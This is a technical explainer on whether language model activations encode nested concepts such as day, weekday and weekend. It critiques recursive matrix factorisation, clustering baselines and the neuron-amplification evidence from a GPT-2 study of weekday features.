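# Whether language model representations contain nested, hierarchical concept structure

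## What it means for a model to hold nested concepts

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Many concepts in text are nested. Monday is a weekday, for example, and a weekday is a day. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a model's output by its internal computation, want to know whether language models also represent such concepts in nested form. They break a model's internal numbers into components, work out which concept each component represents, and look for broad components that cover narrower ones. The result is often a tree, which may reflect how the model computes, but may also come from the training text or the method used to construct it.

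### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token has one running vector, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the vector has 2,048 entries. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. A model therefore has a separate representation of "Monday" at every layer, and the numbers usually differ from one sentence to another.

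Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP layer (short for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately through many neurons. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, write out what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream:

MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here h is the incoming vector, a₁ is how strongly the first neuron fires, and v₁ is a fixed vector for that neuron. So a neuron always pushes the residual stream along the same line, and only the size and sign of the push change with the text. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with the unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. This gives the token's logit, a score that the model then turns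 into a probability.

### Features, and how researchers find them

One neuron often fires for several unrelated concepts, which makes single neurons an awkward unit of analysis. Most researchers instead look for features, which are directions in activation space that are each proposed to represent one concept. This approach assumes the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known illustration comes from word vectors in 2013, before the transformer, where the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was roughly the same as the difference between those for "man" and "woman".

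Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that models represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them this way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models represent on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name the model, the layer, the concept and the test data. This rule also suits claims about concept trees, since a tree found in one layer of GPT-2 is weak evidence about the next layer and even weaker evidence about another model.

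Researchers can find features without choosing them in advance by factorising a matrix of activations. Shafran and colleagues collect the activations of n tokens as the columns of a matrix A and approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices, A ≈ ZY. The k columns of Z are the features, and each column of Y gives the amount of each feature in one token's activation. In their variant, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), these amounts cannot be negative, so the method reconstructs activations only by adding features.

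Suppose A holds one activation for Monday and one for Tuesday. Two features, one per day, rebuild both exactly. So do three features: one for "day", one for whatever is peculiar to Monday, and one for whatever is peculiar to Tuesday. The flat and nested accounts fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on the value of k and on any other preference the researcher builds in, such as one for features that use few neurons.

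A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the more common tool. It is a small separate network that researchers train to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of units called latents. An encoder determines which latents fire for a given activation. Each latent that fires adds its own decoder direction, and the sum should approximate the original activation. Training ensures that only a few latents fire at once. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. This reflects the view that a model has far more features than dimensions and uses only a few of them at a time, which *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) takes as its starting point. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) offers some theoretical support, deriving that under reasonable sparsity one layer can store exponentially more features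 than it has neurons and the next layer can still access them.

Factorisation and SAEs both produce labelled directions, but a label doesn't show that a direction affects the model's output. Researchers usually test this by steering, which means adding the feature to the activations, or amplifying it, and measuring how the output changes. When researchers at Anthropic amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, its text turned to the bridge. The direction can also come from a probe, a simple linear classifier trained on activations. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes adding such a direction to a model's activations, which it calls activation addition. Failures are hard to interpret, though. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction can change from layer to layer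 or from language to language, and that different features are rarely quite perpendicular, so steering one disturbs others.

### Three relations among time words

Time words are a convenient test case, but they are related to each other in several ways at once. Monday is a kind of weekday, and a weekday is a kind of day, so anything true of every weekday is true of Monday. ("Weekday" means Monday to Friday throughout, although Shafran and colleagues sometimes use it for all seven days.)

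A day is also part of a week, and an hour is part of a day. These relations form levels too, but properties do not pass down them. A week has seven days, but Monday does not, because Monday is part of a week rather than a kind of week. By contrast, Monday is a kind of weekday, so a meeting on Monday is on a weekday.

Concepts can also be related by order, which has no levels. Tuesday follows Monday, and the sequence starts again after Sunday, but no day is above another in a hierarchy.

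These relations are easy to confuse in data. Saturday is a kind of weekend day, is part of the weekend, and comes right before Sunday. If an analysis groups Saturday with Sunday and a researcher labels the group "weekend", any of these facts could explain the grouping.

Most experiments on nested concepts test the kind-of relation. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, uses 957 concepts from WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns by kind. Other studies mix kinds with parts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, by Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), includes both in its definition of a concept hierarchy, with Osaka under Japan as a part and dolphin under mammal as a kind. For one experiment, Shafran and colleagues used links from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge,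 including "a tire is part of a car".

There is some reason to doubt that models treat kinds and parts alike, which makes an average over both relations hard to interpret. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists one study that found a direction for country and capital in Llama 2 7B but none for part and whole in general, and a later one that found linear structure for kinds in Llama 3 8B. The two studies used different models and methods, so the contrast between their results is weak evidence that models treat the relations differently.

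### Four claims in one phrase

"The model encodes nested concepts" can mean at least four things.

- Readability: an observer can recover the parent concept from the child's activation, for example "weekday" from the activation at "Monday".
- Addition: the child's vector is the parent's vector plus a refinement, so that Monday = weekday + r, where r is whatever sets Monday apart.
- Sharing: the children of one parent use some of the same neurons or have a direction in common.
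- Control: changing the shared part moves all the children in the model's output, and changing one child's refinement moves only that child.

Papers switch between these claims, even though evidence for one may not support another. A toy model could have seven neurons, one for each day of the week, that write mutually perpendicular directions, and an eighth neuron that writes a direction for the word "weekday".

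In this toy model the parent is perfectly readable. A probe that adds up the five neurons for Monday to Friday gives 1 for every weekday and 0 for Saturday and Sunday. But no two days share a neuron or a direction, and the vector for "weekday" is not a component of any of them, so there is no shared part to change. A probe that adds up the neurons for Monday, Thursday and Saturday works just as well, even though those three days form no concept that anybody uses. Readability is therefore easy to achieve when the children have separate directions and the observer chooses the grouping. It can also fail simply because researchers are looking for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, in which probes told white stones from black ones only 62 to 75% of the time. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers probed for "my stone" against "your stone" instead.

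If we rewire the toy model so that each weekday's neuron writes the "weekday" vector plus a refinement perpendicular to it, addition holds. The weekdays therefore share a direction, but sharing of neurons still fails because no neuron serves two days. If the later layers don't use the "weekday" component, changing it has no effect on the output, so control fails. Readability can also fail. If Saturday's neuron writes the "weekday" vector too, and all the refinements lie along a single line with Saturday's between Tuesday's and Wednesday's, no linear probe can separate weekdays from Saturday.

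Any vector equals any other vector plus the difference between them. Writing a child concept's vector as its parent's vector plus an offset is therefore informative only if the researcher fixes the parent's vector independently of the child and uses the same one for all the children.

Concepts can share neurons or features without the model having a separate feature for their category. If Monday has the activation (1, 1) on two neurons and Tuesday has (1, −1), both days use both neurons, yet the two vectors are perpendicular. If the toy model also had a neuron that fires on capital letters, all seven days would share it, but so would Paris. That neuron would carry no information about weekdays, and amplifying it would promote capitalised words of every sort. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that different cats land near one another in activation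 space because they all activate features such as furriness and pointed ears. A researcher may well label the cluster these shared features produce "cat", but the account doesn't require a separate feature for cats.

An experimenter can test control in the first version of the toy model by adding the sum of the five weekday unembedding vectors to the final residual stream. If the unembedding vectors of all seven days are perpendicular too, this raises each weekday's logit by the squared length of that day's vector, while adding Monday's vector alone raises only Monday's logit. A broad concept with refinements would produce the same pattern, but here the experimenter created the "shared part" by summing, and the model may never write along that direction itself. The result would also be the same if the activation at the word "Monday" did not encode that it is a weekday, because the test measures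 what the model outputs next, not what it has read. Control is better evidence when the shared part comes from the model's own activations, as in Shafran and colleagues' weekday experiment on GPT-2.

Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which probes can test, from whether it uses that representation, which only an intervention can test. Sakata and colleagues therefore score the two separately, and in some of their models the scores differ greatly.

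### Why a tree needs a null baseline

Hierarchical clustering, the most common way to draw a tree, can produce a persuasive picture even when the data has no clear hierarchy. It starts with every item on its own, merges the two closest groups, and repeats until one group is left. Clustering the seven days of the week therefore always takes six merges and produces one tree, whatever the data. Park, Manjourides and colleagues (2009), in *A permutation test for determining significance of clusters*, warn that the method "will always yield clusters even when no clear cluster structure exists".

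If a program built a tree of the seven days of the week by picking every merge at random, Saturday and Sunday would still be merged directly with each other in one tree out of nine. Each of the other six pairs of neighbouring days has the same chance, so nine random trees contain, on average, seven pairs that a reader could take for meaningful.

The remedy is to compare the result with a null baseline, which is the same measurement on data that lack the structure in question. Choosing a suitable baseline can be difficult, as the test that Park and colleagues propose shows. At each fork of the tree, they measure how tightly the items within the two branches cluster. Then they randomly split the same items into two groups of the same sizes, a thousand times, and count how often the random groups cluster as tightly. In their example, twenty points come from two well-separated sources, ten from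 each. The top fork passes easily, with p below 0.001, but a fork that splits the ten points from a single source also passes, at p = 0.010. The clustering had already searched for a tight split, so random splits are too weak a baseline. Park and colleagues call the resulting three-cluster tree a good summary of the data, but it has one cluster too many, since they generated the data from two sources.

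Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2025), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, treat this as double dipping, the use of the same data both to find clusters and to validate them. Their method adds controlled randomness to each merge and computes a p-value that accounts for all the earlier merges. In a hundred runs on thirty points from two clusters, it most often found two clusters. A cruder safeguard is to run the whole procedure, including the search, on structureless data and see what tree it produces.

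For language models, the structureless data can be shuffled labels, random vectors, or an untrained model. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, compared SAE features with a random arrangement and found that features that fire together also lie close together far more than expected by chance. This is real evidence of grouping, but groups need not have levels. Other results have held up less well in such comparisons. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats a published analysis of concept hierarchies, once with categories made of random words and once with untrained unembedding vectors, and finds much the same geometry as for real animal categories.

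A tree that beats chance is not always evidence of nested concepts. If seven points are spaced evenly round a circle in the order of the days, with a little noise to break ties, clustering them will produce a tree of blocks of consecutive days, quite possibly with Saturday and Sunday as one block. Shuffling the labels destroys this pattern, so the tree passes a shuffled-label test even though the data contain only the order of the days. To show that a model represents days as members of broader categories, a researcher has to rule out a circular arrangement as well as chance.

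None of these baselines separates structure in the model from structure in the text it learned from. Doing so requires running the same analysis on counts of how often words occur near each other in that text. If the analysis of those counts already places Monday under weekday and weekday under day, the tree in the activations may just be a copy of that structure.

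## How repeated matrix factorisation builds a tree of features

Shafran and colleagues build their trees by first factorising one layer's activations into a few hundred narrow features. They then factorise those features into a smaller number of broader ones, and repeat this until 50 remain. Every step uses semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), so the shape of the tree depends partly on what SNMF can fit and on the settings the researcher chooses.

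### A single factorisation

In the approximation A ≈ ZY, the matrix A has one row for each neuron in an MLP layer and one column for each token. Each of the k columns of Z is a feature, a pattern of positive and negative weights over the neurons, and the matching row of Y shows how much of that feature is present at each token. The weights also determine the direction that the feature writes into the residual stream, which researchers can use to steer the model.

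The algorithm searches for the Z and Y that minimise ‖A − ZY‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and ZY, while keeping every entry of Y at zero or above. No formula gives the best Z and Y together, so it starts from random values and improves one matrix at a time.

With Y fixed, finding the best Z is ordinary linear regression, which has a closed-form solution:

Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

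Yᵀ is Y with its rows and columns swapped, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse stable. For each feature, the product AYᵀ adds up the activations of all tokens, weighted by how much each token uses that feature. The inverse corrects for features that occur on the same tokens. If there is only one feature and every token uses one unit of it, the feature is the average activation.

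With Z fixed, regression could produce negative amounts. The algorithm instead multiplies each amount by a factor that is never negative:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

The multiplication ⊙, the division and the square root work entry by entry. [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and replaces the others with zero, while [X]₋ keeps the negative entries without their minus signs and replaces the others with zero. The top of the fraction minus the bottom equals Zᵀ(A − ZY), which measures how well each feature matches the part of A that the reconstruction ZY misses. Each amount in Y therefore grows when the reconstruction has too little of its feature and shrinks when it has too much.

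Suppose one feature of length 1 and one token have a dot product of 4. Each step then multiplies the amount y by √(4/y), so an amount that starts at 1 becomes 2, then 2.83, then 3.36, and approaches 4, which is the regression answer. If the dot product is −4, the top of the fraction is zero, so the amount drops to zero in one step and stays there, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

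*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2008) proposed this method and proved that neither update can increase the error. The proof guarantees only a local minimum, so another starting point may lead to a better solution. Ding, Li and Jordan start by clustering the data and then add 0.2 to every amount, because an amount that starts at zero would stay at zero.

Shafran and colleagues add a third step to make the features sparse. In each round, they keep only the 1% of entries in each feature with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2, whose layers are smaller, they keep 5%. This step can increase the error, and Ding and colleagues' proof doesn't cover it, but it turns each feature into a short list of neurons that researchers can compare with other lists. Shafran and colleagues describe 1% as the best setting in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. It gave the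 best steering scores at every layer they tested, but keeping 10% was slightly better for detecting concepts at four of the six layers. All these differences are small compared with the spread between features.

### Why non-negative amounts favour parts

SNMF is a looser version of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). NMF requires both the features and the amounts to be non-negative, so it only works on data without negative entries, such as word counts or pixel brightness. Will, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Neural Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Hierarchical Multilayer Topic Modeling* that NMF can only approximate data by adding features together. If a feature contains a nose, every image that uses it gets a nose, which no other feature can remove. NMF therefore tends to put pieces that occur separately into separate features.

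Lee and Seung made this argument for NMF in 1999. According to Ding and colleagues, researchers hoped that factorising images would produce features such as an eye or a nose, but later experiments showed that NMF features are not always sparse and do not always correspond to parts.

Because activations in many MLP layers can be negative, SNMF allows features to have negative entries and requires only the amount of each feature to be non-negative. It cannot describe Tuesday as a "weekday" feature minus a "Monday" feature, since that would need a negative amount of "Monday". But negative entries in one feature can still cancel positive entries in another at the same neuron, so the argument that features represent parts of a whole is weaker than it is for NMF.

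In an example from Ding and colleagues, SNMF's remaining constraint barely increased the error. They approximated a matrix of five rows and seven columns with two features, using both SNMF and singular value decomposition (SVD), which has no sign constraints and gives the smallest possible error. The error was 0.27944 with SNMF and 0.27940 with SVD. A constraint that reduces accuracy so little may also rule out very few solutions.

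Ding and colleagues arrive at SNMF by relaxing k-means clustering, which assigns every data point to exactly one cluster. In the matrix form of k-means, each column of Y has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the columns of Z are the cluster averages. SNMF allows any non-negative amounts in Y, so a token can belong to several clusters to different degrees. In practice it tends to belong to nearly all of them. Across Ding and colleagues' seven datasets, between 82% and more than 99% of the amounts were non-zero. The 1% rule doesn't prevent this, because it applies to Z, not Y. Whether a feature counts as present in a token, or in another feature, therefore depends on a cut-off.

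### Factorising the features again

Suppose the first factorisation uses 400 features, so that A ≈ Z₀Y₀. Shafran and colleagues now treat Z₀ as the data and factorise it with 200 features, Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁. Substituting this into the first approximation gives

A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀

With d neurons and n tokens, the three matrices have sizes d × 200, 200 × 400 and 400 × n. Each column of Y₁ describes one of the 400 narrow features as a mixture of the 200 broad ones. Two more rounds, with 100 and 50 features, give A ≈ Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁Y₀.

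The rank has to fall at each round. If the second factorisation also had 400 features, it could fit Z₀ perfectly by copying each feature, without grouping any of them.

Anyone repeating the analysis will need to correct the order of the matrices in one formula. Shafran and colleagues write the product correctly when they define the error, but reverse it when they trace broad features back to the text. The reversed formula begins Y₀Y₁, which would multiply a 400 × n matrix by a 200 × 400 one, and this is possible only if n is 200. The correct product, Y₁Y₀, has one row for each of the 200 broad features and one column for each token.

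After factorising level by level, Shafran and colleagues adjust all the matrices together by gradient descent to minimise

½‖A − Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁Y₀‖²

This counteracts a weakness of the purely sequential procedure, in which every level adds its own error. But the formula measures only the final product, which is built from the 50 broadest features. The 400 narrow features it implies, Z₃Y₃Y₂Y₁, are all mixtures of those 50, so the formula doesn't reward narrow features for capturing detail that the broad ones miss. *Deep Matrix Factorizations* (De Handschutter, Gillis and Siebert, 2020) suggests adding a separate error term for each level as an alternative, and lists the choice between the two as an open question.

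To draw the tree, Shafran and colleagues link each broad feature to the narrow features that have the largest amounts of it, and drop every link below a fixed threshold. In one experiment with 500 narrow and 200 broad features, a narrow feature counts as a child if it accounts for at least 2.5% of the parent's total, compared with 0.2% if all 500 had equal shares. They then use the product of the amount matrices to find the contexts in which each feature is strongest, and label the feature by what those contexts have in common. A narrow feature can pass the threshold for two parents, so the result may be a network with overlapping branches rather than a strict tree.

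The recursion comes from Song and Lee (2013), in *Hierarchical Data Representation Model*, but they factorise the amounts again, whereas Shafran and colleagues factorise the features, Z. On a collection of Reuters news articles, Song and Lee's first level had separate features for oil production, oil contracts and oil refining, and the second level combined the three into "oil". Factorising the amounts merges features that the same documents use, while factorising Z merges features that have similar weights on the same neurons, whether or not they occur together. For example, a token is rarely both "Monday" and "Tuesday", so there is little reason to merge these two features based on the amounts, but a strong reason based on Z if they share neurons. Shafran and colleagues' trees are therefore evidence about sharing, the third of the four claims that "nested concepts" can refer to.

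The two versions also define a parent differently. Song and Lee treat a parent as a sum of its children, whereas Shafran and colleagues treat a child as approximately a sum of its parents, and the approximation may leave out whatever makes the child distinctive. De Handschutter and colleagues consider it more natural to factorise the features, because each level's features are then direct combinations of those at the next.

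Both versions are forms of deep matrix factorisation, which De Handschutter and colleagues trace to 2006 work by Cichocki and colleagues. That work fitted one level after another without revisiting earlier ones. Trigeorgis and colleagues later updated all levels repeatedly. On photographs of faces, their three levels corresponded to pose, expression and identity. An expression is not a kind of pose, so the levels of a deep factorisation need not run from narrow concepts to broad ones. The more recent Neural NMF, by Will and colleagues, treats the levels as layers of a neural network. It calculates the amounts at each level from the features, then uses the error to correct the features at all levels.

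### Merging and splitting

Factorising Z at falling ranks builds the tree from the bottom up, by merging. Halving the rank gives each parent two children on average, if every child has only one parent, so the researcher fixes the typical number of branches in advance by choosing the ranks. De Handschutter and colleagues describe a stricter version in which every child must have exactly one parent. If the rank falls by one at each level, this version must merge two clusters each time and leave the others unchanged, which makes it a form of hierarchical clustering.

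Researchers can also build the tree from the top down, by splitting broad features into narrower ones. For example, they can take the tokens on which a "day" feature is strongest and factorise only those tokens' activations to look for features for individual days. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to explain image classifiers. It collects images that a network assigns to one class, such as "parachute", cuts them into crops and factorises the crops' activations with NMF. If one of the resulting concepts is hard to understand, the method selects the 10% of crops that use that concept most and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. A classifier gradually merges the different concepts in a class on the way to its output, so an earlier layer may still keep them apart.

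Fel and colleagues tested the results on people and report that splitting a concept produced more coherent sub-concepts. This supports the method as a way of explaining a classifier, but it doesn't show that a child's vector contains its parent's. The two vectors come from different layers and are linked only by the crops that use them. Splitting also has the same built-in bias as merging. It can return sub-concepts for any concept, because any set of crops can be factorised again.

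### A worked example with seven days

A small example shows when a factorisation recovers real groups and when it produces groups that aren't there. The example has seven features, one for each day of the week, and ten neurons. All seven days share one neuron, Monday to Friday share a second, and Saturday and Sunday share a third. Each day also has one neuron of its own. Every feature therefore has three entries equal to 1 and seven equal to 0, and the squared size of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) is 21.

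The best single parent captures about 59% of this squared size. If we scale its weight on the neuron that all days share to 1, its weight is 0.79 on the Monday-to-Friday neuron and 0.21 on the weekend neuron. The Monday-to-Friday weight is larger because there are more weekdays to fit. A researcher would probably label this feature "day", although it leans towards weekdays.

Two parents can capture 16 of the 21 units, or about 76%. One solution uses the average of the five weekday features as one parent and the average of the two weekend features as the other. These averages reproduce the shared neurons exactly but average out the days' own neurons, which leaves an error of 4 for the weekdays and 1 for the weekend. Other solutions are equally good, but in all of them Monday to Friday have identical amounts of each parent, and so do Saturday and Sunday, so the factorisation recovers the two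 groups.

If we remove the two group neurons, each day has only the neuron common to all days and its own, and the squared size falls to 14. If we then split the days into groups of a and b days and use the two group averages as parents, the error is (a − 1) + (b − 1), which is always 5 because a + b = 7. Every split therefore captures 9 of the 14 units, or about 64%, and no other pair of parents captures more.

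There are 63 ways to divide seven days into two groups, and all of them are equally good. Grouping Monday, Thursday and Saturday apart from the other days works as well as separating weekdays from the weekend. A gradual ordering also works equally well, with every day using one unit of the first parent and an amount of the second that rises steadily from 0 on Monday to 6 on Sunday. The algorithm still returns two parents because k is 2, and random starting values can determine which two.

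| Number of parents | Captured with group neurons | Captured without group neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 57% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% |
| 3 | 81% | 71% |

The gains in fit from adding parents show whether there are groups, which can't be determined from the fit at a single rank. With group neurons, the second parent adds 17 percentage points and the third only 5. Without them, the second and third each add 7, so there is no reason to stop at two.

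### Ranks, thresholds and tied solutions

Real activations rarely show such a clear drop, which makes the ranks hard to choose. Will and colleagues note that the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with the number of levels, and that a large gap between neighbouring ranks increases the error. Shafran and colleagues' sequence of 400, 200, 100 and 50 simply halves the rank each time. For their tree of time words, they asked a language model for 200 sentences, so the first level has about two features per sentence, and some could easily describe a single phrase. In one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, features detected concepts less reliably as their number rose from 100 to 400, possibly because the layer had fewer meaningful concepts than features.

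Even with the right rank, several sets of parents can fit equally well. In the example with group neurons, call the weekday average w and the weekend average e. We can replace this pair with e and w − e. Saturday and Sunday each use one unit of e, while Monday to Friday each use one unit of both, since e + (w − e) = w. All the amounts are non-negative and the reconstruction is the same. But e now has all seven days as children and w − e has Monday to Friday, so a researcher would probably label them "day" and "weekday" instead of "weekend" and "weekday". Yet e still contains the weekend neuron at full strength. Even if we enforce sparsity by keeping only the two largest entries in each parent, the two pairs give identical reconstructions.

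De Handschutter and colleagues point out that inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between any two neighbouring matrices in the product leaves the error unchanged but can completely change the interpretation. Constraints such as non-negativity limit this freedom but don't always remove it. Will and colleagues note that NMF has a unique solution under certain conditions, but they know of no such result for the hierarchical version.

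The method then keeps a link only if the child's share of the parent's total reaches a threshold. In the "day" and "weekday" version, each of the seven days accounts for 14% of the "day" feature's total, and each of the five weekdays accounts for 20% of the "weekday" feature's total. A 15% threshold would remove every link to "day" and keep every link to "weekday". Broad parents are more likely to lose links because their total is divided among more children. Under Shafran and colleagues' 2.5% rule, no parent can have more than 40 children, and a parent with 50 children of equal share would lose them all.

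Running the algorithm from several starting points helps check whether it finds the same features and tree each time. Ding and colleagues found that repeated runs of NMF on their data gave very similar features and identical clusters. Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of starting SNMF and got similar average scores for detection and steering, but similar scores don't guarantee that the features or the tree are the same.

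Stable results can also be misleading, because they may come from the scale of the features. We can double a column of Z₀ and halve the matching row of Y₀ without changing their product, but an error in the doubled column then counts four times as much in the next round. If we double Monday's feature in the example without group neurons, the 63-way tie disappears, and the best pair of parents separates Monday from the other six days. Every run that finds the best fit returns this division, although no group of neurons corresponds to it.

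*A Generalized Hierarchical Nonnegative Tensor Decomposition* (2021) criticises hierarchical factorisations for using only part of the previous level's result. In Shafran and colleagues' recursion, the second round uses Z₀ but not Y₀, so it has no direct information about how often each feature occurs. However, they scale the amounts in Y₀ to unit length and rescale Z₀ to keep the product unchanged. This requires scaling each feature's row of Y₀ separately. A text with four times as many Mondays would then double the size of Monday's column in Z₀. Word frequency in the chosen sentences could therefore change the tree, even if the model's neurons responded to each day in the same way.

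A null baseline for groups should preserve these differences in scale and the neurons that all days share. Shuffling everything would only test whether the days have anything in common. A researcher could keep each feature's weights on the shared neurons, shuffle its other weights among the remaining neurons, and repeat the whole recursion. In the example without group neurons, the second parent would then add no more to the real data than to the shuffled data.

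## The test on days, weekdays and weekends

Shafran and colleagues study the days of the week more closely than any other group of concepts. They built a tree of features from sentences about time, counted the neurons shared by the features for the seven days, and amplified those neurons to see which words became more likely. The amplification is their best evidence that a language model combines broad and narrow components. They also tested parent and child features across a wider range of concepts, but the baseline was so weak that almost any mixture of features would beat it.

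### Two hundred sentences about time

Shafran and colleagues generated the text for the tree with o4-mini-high, a language model from OpenAI. They asked it for 200 sentences about days, months, years and dates, with more than ten instances of each term. The names of the days and months alone make nineteen terms, which would need at least 209 mentions, so either many sentences mention several terms or some terms fall short of the target. The feature for a single day is therefore probably based on a few dozen mentions at most. By comparison, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), another study of weekdays, uses 49,678 excerpts of web text that end in the name of a day.

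The prompt also asked for "both broad and specific terms" and for sentences sorted under labels, so the text was already organised by level before GPT-2 processed it. A tree drawn from it could partly reflect that organisation.

Shafran and colleagues ran the sentences through GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019, and applied their recursive factorisation. The narrowest features correspond to single days. Shafran and colleagues labelled the next features up as the middle of the week, the end of the week and the weekend, and "day of week" is further up. The weekend feature was strongest where the text mentioned Saturday, Sunday or the word "weekend".

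"Weekend" and "day of week" are ordinary categories, but the middle and the end of the week are stretches of consecutive days. Such stretches could come from the order of the days alone, as in the example of seven points on a circle. Shafran and colleagues don't describe a group for Monday to Friday. They also don't compare the tree with one from shuffled features, so it is hard to know how much of its shape to attribute to GPT-2.

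### Neurons that the days have in common

Counting shared neurons gives clearer evidence of groups. Shafran and colleagues marked the neurons with the largest weights in each feature, then counted how many marked neurons each pair of features shares. (In their notation, where each column of Z is a feature, this count is Z̄ᵀZ̄. They print Z̄Z̄ᵀ, which would compare neurons instead of features.) They did this for the seven day features and some randomly chosen features from the same factorisation.

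All seven days share a core of neurons, while the random features overlap little with them. Chance can't explain the shared core. An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. If the threshold keeps 5% of them, two random sets would share about eight neurons on average, but seven random sets would share only about 0.000002. Neurons that are active on most text make overlap more likely, but the random features could include those neurons too.

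Saturday and Sunday also share more neurons with each other than with the other five days, and Monday to Friday share more among themselves than with the weekend. The order of the days doesn't easily explain this. Sunday is next to both Saturday and Monday but shares more neurons with Saturday, and Monday shares more with Thursday than with Sunday, even though Sunday is closer. This overlap is better evidence than the tree for a division into weekdays and weekend.

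It is less clear what the core represents. Some of its neurons could respond to capital letters, as the extra neuron in the toy model does, or to words that follow "on" or help to give a date. Months would be a more demanding comparison than random features, because their names are also capitalised and appear in dates. If the month features used the same core, "calendar word" would be a better label than "day". Shared neurons can also have a numerical role. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of calculations with weekdays and other cyclic concepts in Llama, describes a neuron that tracks whether a number is even and another with a period of five. Both behave consistently across four tasks.

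Shafran and colleagues also infer from the count that each day has neurons of its own, because every feature shares more neurons with itself than with any other. But a feature shares all its marked neurons with itself, so it can never share more with another feature. Suppose three features use neurons 1 and 2, neurons 2 and 3, and neurons 1 and 3. Each feature shares two neurons with itself and one with each of the others, yet none has a neuron of its own.

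### Amplifying the shared and the separate neurons

For the intervention, Shafran and colleagues switched to GPT-2 Large. They gave it the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the neurons common to all seven day features or the neurons that belong to only one. They then measured how much the next-token logit for each day's name changed.

| Neurons amplified | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
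|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday only | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Wednesday only | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Thursday only | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Friday only | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Saturday only | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
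| Sunday only | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |
| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The shared neurons raise all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. A day's own neurons raise that day by 0.5 to 4.5 and lower the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions are Thursday's neurons, which raise Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raise Sunday by 0.7.

The separate neurons have clearly specific effects, since the largest value in each of the seven rows belongs to the matching day. If each column were equally likely to have the largest value, this would happen about once in 800,000 tries.

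However, these neurons often lower the other days more than they raise their own. Tuesday's neurons raise Tuesday by only 0.5 and lower the other six days by 2.7 on average. They push against days in general as well as adding "Tuesday" to a general "day" component. If the effects are additive, amplifying the shared neurons together with Tuesday's own would raise Tuesday by 6.2 and the other days by between 1.9 and 3.6. The result therefore meets only part of the definition of control, under which changing one child's refinement should move only that child.

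The row for the shared neurons has a more serious gap, because the table contains only day names. Adding 5.8 to Monday's logit multiplies its odds by about 330 against any token whose logit stays the same. But if every token's logit rose by 5.8, no probability would change. The shared neurons might promote days, all calendar words or all capitalised words. Logits for "January", "weekend", "Paris" and a few common words would help distinguish these possibilities. The gap doesn't affect the specificity of the separate neurons, which concerns differences between days.

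Shafran and colleagues conclude that core neurons encode "day", others narrow this down to weekday or weekend, and still others to a single day. The intervention tests only the highest and lowest levels. To test the middle one, they would have to amplify the neurons that Saturday and Sunday share with no other day. If the account is right, this should raise Saturday, Sunday and probably "weekend", but not Monday.

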